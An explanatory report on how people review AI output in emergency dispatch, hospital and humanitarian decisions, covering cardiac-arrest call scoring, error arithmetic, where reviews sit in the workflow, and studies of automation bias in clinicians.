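# Human review and input data checks in AI-assisted emergency and humanitarian decisions

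## What does it mean for a person to oversee an urgent AI-assisted decision?

Emergency services, hospitals and relief agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help people decide quickly who needs help and what to send. Some programs score emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Others warn a hospital ward that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), mark collapsed buildings on satellite images, or summarise field reports for an aid agency. A person usually remains responsible for the decision. Human oversight covers all the ways people set up, watch, check, correct or stop the AI system that informs that decision. A human review is one act of oversight, in which a person examines a particular input, output or decision. A review point is the place in the workflow where a human review happens.

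Such tools are already common in the centres that answer 911, the North American emergency number. Carey (2026), in *Survey: 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI*, reported on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The 42% includes both centres that use AI every day and centres that are still evaluating it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same research, by the professional association APCO International and RapidSOS, a technology company that serves the sector. Its higher share is probably due to the looser word "exploring". Neither figure measures how many centres show dispatchers AI output during a live emergency.

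The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work: transcribing calls, translating, and handling non-emergency lines. In Utah, 24 of 28 centres already use AI for non-emergency calls, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley*. This routine work still affects urgent decisions. The Salt Lake Valley chatbot has to transfer a caller to 911 when a situation becomes an emergency, and a mistranscribed or mistranslated word can mislead everyone who later relies on it.

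### One call, from the caller's words to the ambulance

In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested a model that scores emergency calls as people speak (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. The dispatcher must recognise this from the caller's description, send help, and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), chiefly chest compressions, until the ambulance arrives.

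The caller's words are the first data, and they can be wrong before any software runs. A frightened relative may describe a dying person's gasps as breathing. In 25 of the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen analysis, the caller could not get to the patient. The dispatcher's questions also shape what the caller reports. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety technology?*, warn that an undertrained call-taker may feed bad data into systems that a whole agency relies on. A person can also step in most easily at this stage, because a dispatcher who doubts an answer can ask again whether the patient's chest is moving.

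Speech recognition software then typically turns the audio into text. A bad line, an unfamiliar accent or two people shouting at once can cause errors in the transcript, and losing "not" from "he's not breathing" reverses the meaning. A dispatcher listening to the live call can notice such an error if the transcript is on screen and they have time to read it.

Every second during a call, the Copenhagen model calculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. It can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect, because it relies on patterns in past calls that the current call may not resemble. That risk grows when an agency uses a model in a new place. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. In 11 of them, researchers developed a model, but none tested it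 on independent data, such as calls from another city or institution.

When the probability passes a preset alert threshold, a conspicuous warning appears on the dispatcher's main screen. In the Copenhagen trial, the warning appeared on average about 83 seconds into the call. Because of downtime, the model processed only 169,049 of 226,130 calls, about three-quarters. Under the trial's masking, a dispatcher who saw no warning could not tell a low score from a model that was not running.

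The warning was advisory, so the dispatcher was free to ignore it. If the dispatcher heeded it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. A dispatcher may accept a wrong alert out of automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output without enough checking, or may dismiss a correct one. In the trial, the alerts did not significantly raise the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised. After sending the vehicles, the dispatcher can still redirect them or call them back. Supervisors can later replay the recording and change the alert threshold or the training.

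### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert on a call that is not a cardiac arrest, and a missed case is an arrest that triggers no alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The Copenhagen model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%.

Both numbers sound high, and neither gives the chance that a particular alert is right. That chance is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the true cases are among everything the system examines. Take an illustrative 10,000 calls of which 70 are cardiac arrests, a base rate of 0.7%, and apply the Copenhagen accuracy figures:

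| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 258 | 318 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,672 | 9,682 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The model flags 85% of the 70 arrests, about 60, and misses about 10. It also flags 2.6% of the 9,930 other calls, which makes about 258 false alarms. Of 318 alerts, then, 60 are true, or 19%: roughly one in five. With *b* for the base rate, the general rule is

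positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

Blomberg and colleagues measured 17.8% in practice, slightly lower because arrests made up 0.66% of their calls.

Most alerts are false because there are about 142 other calls for every arrest, so even a small error rate among those calls produces more false alerts than true ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 71% of alerts would be true if arrests were ten times as common, and about 2% if they were ten times rarer. An agency therefore cannot predict what share of its alerts will be true from a system's sensitivity and specificity unless it also knows how common arrests are among its own calls.

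Lowering the alert threshold makes the system flag more calls, so it misses fewer arrests but raises more false alarms. A threshold of zero flags every call, which gives perfect sensitivity but no useful information. Choosing a threshold sensibly also requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that about 30 in 100 calls with a score of 30% turn out to be arrests. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 model-development studies had assessed calibration.

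People make the same two kinds of error. Copenhagen's dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6%. On the illustrative 10,000 calls, they would recognise about 54 arrests and wrongly suspect about 40, so they would miss more patients than the model but raise far fewer false alarms. Recognition also varies between cities. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*, which used calls from 2016 onwards in which nobody had yet begun CPR, reported that dispatchers recognised 71% of arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. These figures come from a different selection of calls, so they are not exactly comparable with the model's 85%, but a model of that quality could help Copenhagen's dispatchers much more than Oslo's.

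### What is different about urgent decisions

Urgency, time pressure and complexity set crises apart from other fields that use AI, according to SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission. A careful second look takes time in ordinary office work too, but in an emergency the delay may harm the patient.

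HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 173 million American 911 calls. Among suspected cardiac arrests in 2025, about 14% of patients died at the scene when an ambulance came within five minutes, 52% when it took up to ten, and nearly 67% when it took up to twenty. The newspaper did not tie any single death to a slow ambulance, and the gap probably reflects more than driving time, since long waits are most common in rural areas, where other circumstances differ too. For half of all critical calls, the wait is now at least eight minutes. A 20-second check is short by comparison, but if it delays the dispatcher's recognition of a cardiac arrest, it also delays the first compressions, because telephone CPR starts only after that recognition.

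The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. A patient can die if an arrest is missed, while a false alarm temporarily takes an ambulance away from other patients. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. The increase is modest partly because most of the false alerts were on calls that got a full cardiac arrest response anyway. A false alarm would matter more to an agency with no ambulance to spare. Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that the system classifies correctly, counts both kinds of error equally. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.3% of the illustrative calls correctly but miss all 70 arrests.

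Often nobody learns whether a decision was right in time to use that knowledge. The Copenhagen researchers identified which calls had been cardiac arrests by matching them to a national registry long after the calls had ended. For some decisions, no such record exists. SAPEA contrasts weather forecasts, which observers can compare with what happened, with questions about human behaviour, vulnerability or resilience, where what is to be measured depends on its context. An aid agency that sends food to one district and not to its neighbour does not find out what would have happened if it had done the opposite. A correct warning may also look like a false alarm if it prompts early treatment that stops an infection from becoming sepsis.

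An action is reversible if someone can halt or undo it before most of its harm occurs, using resources the service can spare, and irreversible if nobody can. Sending an ambulance is reversible because the dispatcher can recall it. Starting chest compressions is also reversible because the caller can stop when the patient pushes the caller's hands away. Leaving a patient in cardiac arrest without compressions for ten minutes is irreversible. Some actions can be only partly corrected. A commander can send a search team back to a building it left too early, but the people inside may have died by then. An aid agency can put a family back on a food list, but it can't undo the meals the family has already missed.

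Whether an action can be reversed depends as much on the surrounding arrangements as on the action itself. An ambulance can be recalled only while someone keeps looking for a reason to recall it and can reach the crew. Doing nothing is also an action, and often the irreversible one. A rule that makes staff wait for confirmation before they respond risks permanent harm to a patient in true cardiac arrest, even though the rule may look cautious.

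### Three design questions

An agency that introduces an AI system for urgent decisions has to decide where in the workflow a person reviews its output, how to validate the input data, and how much accuracy to trade for speed. Input validation means checking that the data are complete, correct, current and of the kind the model was built for. The agency balances accuracy against speed by setting the alert threshold and the time allowed for each check. Operations managers may decide the workflow, engineers the data checks and clinicians the threshold, but each choice affects the others.

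Suppose that, in the 10,000 calls, poor audio causes 130 of the 258 false alarms, and that 6 of the 60 correctly flagged arrests also come from calls with poor audio. The figures 130 and 6 are invented for this example. The centre adds an input check that withholds the model's score whenever the sound falls below a set quality. Alerts drop from 318 to 182, and the share that are correct rises from 19% to about 30%. However, 6 arrests no longer trigger an alert, so those patients depend on the dispatcher to recognise the arrest without the model's help.

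The check's value depends on when the dispatcher reviews the alert. If a dispatcher reviews each alert before sending anything, and a review takes 20 seconds, the check saves about 45 minutes of attention over 10,000 calls. That is too little to justify losing 6 warnings, unless having fewer alerts makes dispatchers take the remaining ones more seriously. If the ambulance instead leaves on the alert and the dispatcher reviews the call while it is on the road, the check prevents up to 130 needless departures, which could matter a great deal to a rural service with two vehicles. The centre might then accept some extra departures by lowering the threshold on clear calls, to flag arrests it had been missing. It could also keep the scores on noisy calls and have the screen prompt the dispatcher to repeat the question about breathing, which turns the data check into a human review and adds a few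 seconds to the call.

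## At which points in the workflow can a person review?

As the noisy-audio example showed, the timing of human review affects how useful other checks are. An agency can place human review at eight points, which the table lists in workflow order, from setting up the system to reviewing finished cases.

| Review point | Errors a person can catch there | Errors a person cannot catch there | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
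| Choosing and cleaning inputs | Missing, garbled or outdated data | Model errors on good data | Days or weeks before use; seconds per case if repeated live |
| Setting thresholds before use | A poor overall balance of misses and false alarms | A mistake on any single case | Days or weeks before use; none in the emergency |
| Judging the case before seeing the AI output | Misses and false alarms, if the person reads the case differently | Errors the person shares with the AI, such as a caller's mistake | A full assessment of every case |
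| Judging with the output in view | Output that plainly conflicts with the evidence | Plausible errors that sway the reviewer | Seconds to minutes per case |
| Approving before action | False alarms and badly chosen actions | Cases the system never put forward | A delay to every action, longer if the approver is busy |
| Vetoing within a time window | Wrong actions that someone notices in time | Missed cases and subtle errors | The length of the window |
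| Reviewing after action, with power to recall | Wrong actions that are still reversible | Harm already done | No delay, but crews stay committed until the recall |
| Auditing samples later | Repeated errors, including misses if outcomes are known | The error in the case itself, and most rare errors | No delay; staff hours afterwards |

A person who reviews only what the system flags can't find what it missed. Dai and Singh discuss this problem in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, using screening for diabetic eye disease as the example. If an AI test decides who sees the eye specialist, a patient with a false negative gets no referral, so the specialist can't correct the error. If the AI gives its opinion after the consultation, the specialist has already examined the patient. Similarly, if a dispatcher only approves or rejects cardiac arrest alerts, the cardiac arrests that the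 system misses get no review unless someone also listens to the calls without alerts.

A person can also review a call after an AI has interviewed the caller. In Snohomish County, Washington, an AI system called Ava answers the non-emergency line and tells callers that a dispatcher will review the call, according to FOX 13's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The dispatcher can spot an emergency in what the caller told Ava, but has to call back to ask about anything Ava didn't.

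Approval and veto differ in what happens when nobody responds. An ambulance that needs approval waits if the approver is on another call. If the approver instead has 20 seconds to veto, the ambulance leaves after that time unless they veto it. Approval therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, such as taking a family off a food list, while a veto suits actions where waiting does more harm than a mistaken start.

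Review is less effective when people have very little time for it. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25. Having many cases to review has a similar effect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An agency can reduce the load through selective prediction, in which the model leaves only some cases to a person.

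Reviewing with the output in view can also save time, especially when the work is mostly writing. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) reported spending about 26 minutes on a CT scan and its report unaided, and 13 minutes when they could edit an AI draft. An agency loses much of that saving if it makes staff write their own version before they see the AI's.

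Audits come too late for the patient, but they are the main way to find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Small samples often miss rare errors. If an error affects one call in 1,000, a random sample of 100 calls has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 calls. Seattle Fire Department staff can review only a small percentage of 911 medical calls, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026). The department first used AI from the Danish company Corti to check completed calls, which let it cover many more. But an AI auditor also makes errors, and if it uses the same model as the system it audits, it will probably miss the same calls.

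### "In the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop"

Agencies and vendors often describe human oversight with three labels, though usage varies. A person "in the loop" usually takes part in each decision before the action happens. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. A person "over the loop" sets the rules and reviews overall performance without following individual cases.

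Each label covers several rows of the table. "In the loop" applies to a dispatcher who forms an opinion before the alert appears, one who reads the alert first, and one who only clicks "approve". "On the loop" applies to both a ten-second veto and a recall ten minutes later. "Over the loop" applies to both the engineer who cleans the data before launch and the auditor who samples calls a year afterwards. The labels also don't specify what the person can see, how long they have, or what happens if they do nothing.

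Faas and colleagues instead sort oversight by whether it happens while people design the system, while it runs, or when they inspect it later. They also take up four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. A supervisor who follows 40 calls on a dashboard is "on the loop" but may hear none of them, and so lack the knowledge to recognise a problem.

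### The arithmetic of two checkers

When a person and an AI both examine a case, the agency needs a rule for disagreements. If either can trigger a response, the pair misses a case only when both miss it. If both must agree, a single miss prevents the response, but a false alarm triggers one only when both make it.

Write *m* for the share of true cases a checker misses and *f* for the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, with subscripts A for the AI and P for the person. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, then:

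- either may trigger: misses = *m*ₐ × *m*ₚ, false alarms = *f*ₐ + *f*ₚ − *f*ₐ × *f*ₚ
- both must agree: misses = *m*ₐ + *m*ₚ − *m*ₐ × *m*ₚ, false alarms = *f*ₐ × *f*ₚ

The next table applies these formulas to the Copenhagen accuracy figures and the illustrative 10,000 calls, 70 of them cardiac arrests.

| Rule | Missed arrests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 258 |
| Dispatcher alone | 16 | 40 |
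| Either may trigger | 2 | 297 |
| Both must agree | 24 | 1 |

Two missed arrests would be an excellent result, but the figure holds only if the model and the dispatcher miss arrests independently. A mumbling caller or a patient who still gasps makes a call hard for both. Copenhagen's data also suggest that they tend to miss the same arrests. Dispatchers there missed 22.5% of arrests overall, but only about 8% (54 of 654) of the confirmed arrests that the model had flagged. The two figures come from somewhat different selections of calls, and some dispatchers had seen the model's alert. Still, if dispatchers did so much better on the arrests the model found, they must have done worse on the ones it missed, where a second checker is most needed.

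Without independence, the rule for "either may trigger" becomes

misses = *m*ₐ × (the share of the AI's misses that the person also misses).

The second term depends partly on the order of the work. In an invented example, an AI misses 15% of true cases. A reviewer who judges each case before seeing the AI's output catches half of those misses, leaving 7.5% of cases missed. If the same reviewer sees the AI's "no alert" first, they catch only a fifth, leaving 12% missed. Among 1,000 true cases, 45 more patients would then go without a timely response, although the model and the reviewer are equally skilled in both versions.

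The gain from judging first can disappear if the reviewer has the final word instead, because the reviewer can also overrule the AI when it is right. In this example, the AI correctly flags 850 of the 1,000 cases. If judging first led the reviewer to reject an extra 5.3% of those flags, the reviewer would miss 45 more patients, which would cancel the gain. Researchers testing the order of judgement therefore need to measure what happens both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

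### Should the person or the AI judge first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (2026). They gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Doctors who answered first and revised after seeing it scored 82%, up from 75% for their first answers. The 3-point gap may be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI-first group also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but that difference was not significant.

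The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that drew the doctors towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. A weaker model could lower them. Order also affected the AI's answers. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and in 48% of a sample of these cases the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, that happened in 3%. The doctor's answers influenced the model at times even though it was instructed to disregard them. An agency that wants two separate opinions should therefore run the model without the person's answer and hide the result until the person has committed to an answer.

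An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), looked more closely at wrong advice. It asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, against 65% among those who judged the X-rays before seeing it. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 66% for the other group, but with so few participants this gap is within the margin of error. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often radiologists accepted a flag (67% and 65%), possibly because they examined those more carefully anyway. Judging first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

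The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI initially disagreed, so they rejected much of its useful advice along with its errors. Confidence may explain part of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, and found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

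Other experiments have had mixed results on whether making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice protects people from bad advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which judging first improved the joint performance of people and AI. *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) reports an online experiment with 300 people in a fictional student-support service, in which judging first unexpectedly increased reliance on wrong advice. One possible reason is that people without expertise in a task treat the AI's answer as a correction, while experts defend their own answers.

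A narrower first judgement may work better than a full one. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had some of its 233 participants work through the same steps as a fact-checking AI before they saw its advice, and this could help when the advice was misleading. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 difficult questions. Seeing the model's suggested answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not significantly improve it where the model was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

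No participant in these experiments faced the time pressure of an emergency call, but a narrow first judgement would still be easy to try in dispatch. By the time the Copenhagen warning appeared, the dispatcher had usually been forming an opinion for over a minute. The dispatcher could preserve that opinion by pressing one key, before any alert appears, to record whether the patient is breathing normally.

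Such a record would also help later audits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists who checked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and could see the AI's result as they worked. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The data cannot show which, because nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the flag, and only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan within 30 days. If radiologists recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's result on even a small random share of scans, the hospital could tell which explanation was right.

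### Seattle's note-taking pilot

The Seattle Fire Department has planned two human reviews within one task. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot of at least six months, starting in August 2026, in which an app from Corti helps ambulance crews write patient records. Crews use the app when they are already with the patient, so it does not affect who gets an ambulance. The department separately uses Corti's AI to prompt dispatchers to route some 911 callers to a nurse-staffed call centre, as Beekman (2026) reported.

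The work runs in this order:

1. A paramedic or emergency medical technician tells the patient about the app, and leaves it off if the patient objects. The crew takes handwritten notes as usual, and these remain the authoritative source.
2. The app transcribes the conversation.
3. The crew member compares the transcript with the notes and corrects it.
4. A language model reads the corrected transcript and puts facts such as blood pressure, medicines and allergies into a form, with links back to the transcript.
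5. The crew member checks those facts, corrects them, and pastes them into the medical record.

The first check can catch mishearings. Suppose a patient says "I stopped taking warfarin", a blood thinner, and the transcript reads "I started taking warfarin". If the crew member overlooks this, the model will list warfarin as a current medicine, and the link will lead to the transcript sentence that supports the entry. The second check is better suited to the model's own errors, such as an allergy it left out or a pulse reading in the wrong field. The crew member would have to go back to the notes or ask the patient to catch the warfarin error at that stage.

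The assessment calls both checks "human in the loop" and counts two as better than one. The benefit of the second check depends on what it compares. For example, if the first check catches 70 of 100 transcription errors, a second, independent check that catches 70% of the rest would leave 9 in the record. A crew member who only follows the links to the transcript might catch 10% of the rest, which would leave 27. The same person may also do both checks, so someone who misheard a dose at the bedside could approve it both times.

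The handwritten notes matter most here, because the crew makes them before seeing any AI output. Firehouse's *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* describes an emergency report's basic function as capturing what responders themselves observed and did while the details are fresh. If crews start writing less because the app is listening, they lose the separate account they use to check its output. The pilot makes no audio recording, so nobody can listen again to settle a doubt.

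A footnote in the assessment allows the order of the analysis to change during the pilot. If the model processed the transcript before anyone had corrected it, transcription errors would reach the model, and the crew member might do both checks with the AI's summary already in view. Once a crew member completes their part of the medical record, the record locks. Staff can then add a correction but generally cannot delete the original entry, which the hospital may already have read.

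## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Both checks in Seattle's pilot work only if the crew member notices that a plausible record is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely and can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output, such as by pasting an invented allergy into the record. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a dispatcher stops suspecting a cardiac arrest because no alert has appeared. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Experiments often focus on commission errors, which researchers can produce by planting wrong advice.

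### Why people accept wrong output

Accepting an AI's answer without checking it saves effort and is often sensible. If a system is right 95% of the time, a call-taker who never checks it is also right 95% of the time, and has more attention left for the caller. But the wrong answers usually look just like the right ones.

Past accuracy also builds trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions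 first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to the trust those suggestions created.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In their final estimates, they weighted their own earlier answer at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44 on average. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer.

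The experts had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. The researchers also counted how often an expert moved from the correct side of a medically important 25% threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown, but the resulting answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so a wrong AI estimate misled people more often than that. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without an AI.

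Shared responsibility may also make people less careful. A dispatcher may assume that the software's developers have dealt with its errors, while the developers count on the dispatcher to catch them. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences list this among the likely causes of automation bias in hospitals, along with fatigue and time pressure. Researchers cannot test the effect of shared responsibility in experiments where each participant works alone.

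### Trained doctors and planted errors

In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues described a trial to measure automation bias in doctors. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, or ignore it and use their usual resources.

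Half the doctors could see error-free AI recommendations. The other half could also see six recommendations, but the researchers had planted errors in three of them. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnoses in the group with planted errors were also less accurate (76.1% against 90.5%). Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

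The scores also include the three cases in which both groups received correct recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where it would be about 28 points.

The trial does not show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it, because the comparison group saw error-free advice and nobody worked without AI. Doctors without AI might have scored above or below 73.3%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that did make that comparison, with 50 doctors. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Pakistani results also do not show how much harm to expect in practice, since few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in half of all cases.

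Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect. A senior colleague might mislead a doctor just as easily. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. If people defer to machines in particular, the group told it came from an AI should make more errors.

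Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment like this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference. 42% of the internal and emergency medicine doctors and 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with inaccurate advice.

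This result supports the objection, but human experts wrote all the advice, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label "AI". A language model's fluent style might persuade people more than a colleague's brief note. To test both effects, researchers could repeat the Pakistani trial with some advice written by people and some by models, vary the label independently of who wrote the advice, and add a group that gets no advice.

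The choice of remedy depends on whether people trust machines too much or tend to follow any advice. A reminder that the advice comes from a fallible machine might help in the first case but would do less in the second. Asking staff whether they trust a system may not reveal the problem. The radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly change their accuracy.

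### Experience does not always correct the error

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people stop trusting an AI once they see its predictions fail. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

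The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
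| Drug works (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works (105 doctors) | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless (118 doctors) | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, they treated about 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and a smaller share of the others. Treated patients recovered 70% of the time and untreated patients 20%, so about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group recovered, against 48% of the other group. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average doctor left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison.

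In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, but the doctors treated more "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw about 16 of them recover after taking the drug, compared with about 8 in the other group. The doctors may have remembered these recoveries without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway.

The doctors had far less information than they would have at work, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any earlier tests. The objection that wrong information from any source might mislead people applies here too. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not present the labels as AI-based.

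A dispatch centre that follows up only the calls with alerts could overrate its model in a similar way.

### Realistic settings and time pressure

Most randomised studies of AI-assisted diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A written case usually presents the facts in order, while a dispatcher has to draw them out of a frightened caller. It also leaves out interruptions, tiredness and the fear of harming someone. Studies using written cases may underestimate how well people catch errors, because participants cannot go back and examine the patient. They may also overestimate it, because a participant who finds one planted error may start looking for more, whereas a dispatcher may stop looking after weeks without seeing an obvious mistake.

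Doctors caught most of the unsafe AI recommendations in a more realistic simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a mock intensive care room, 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and could question a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six sepsis patients, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if cases where they asked for a senior opinion are included.

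Several features of the simulation made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already chosen their own doses, knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, and were under no time pressure. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more than usual at its explanations, the chart or the monitor. They probably recognised the bad doses from what they already knew, which would help them less with a subtle error.

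Doctors also improved on poor AI advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 228 American critical care doctors made six difficult treatment decisions. Those who saw simple AI recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time.

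There is less evidence about urgent work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for treating serious injuries in an online experiment with 35 medical providers. The providers were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, but there was a trade-off between accuracy and time. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people with only 10 seconds disagreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than people with more time. Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in one study and reduced it in another.

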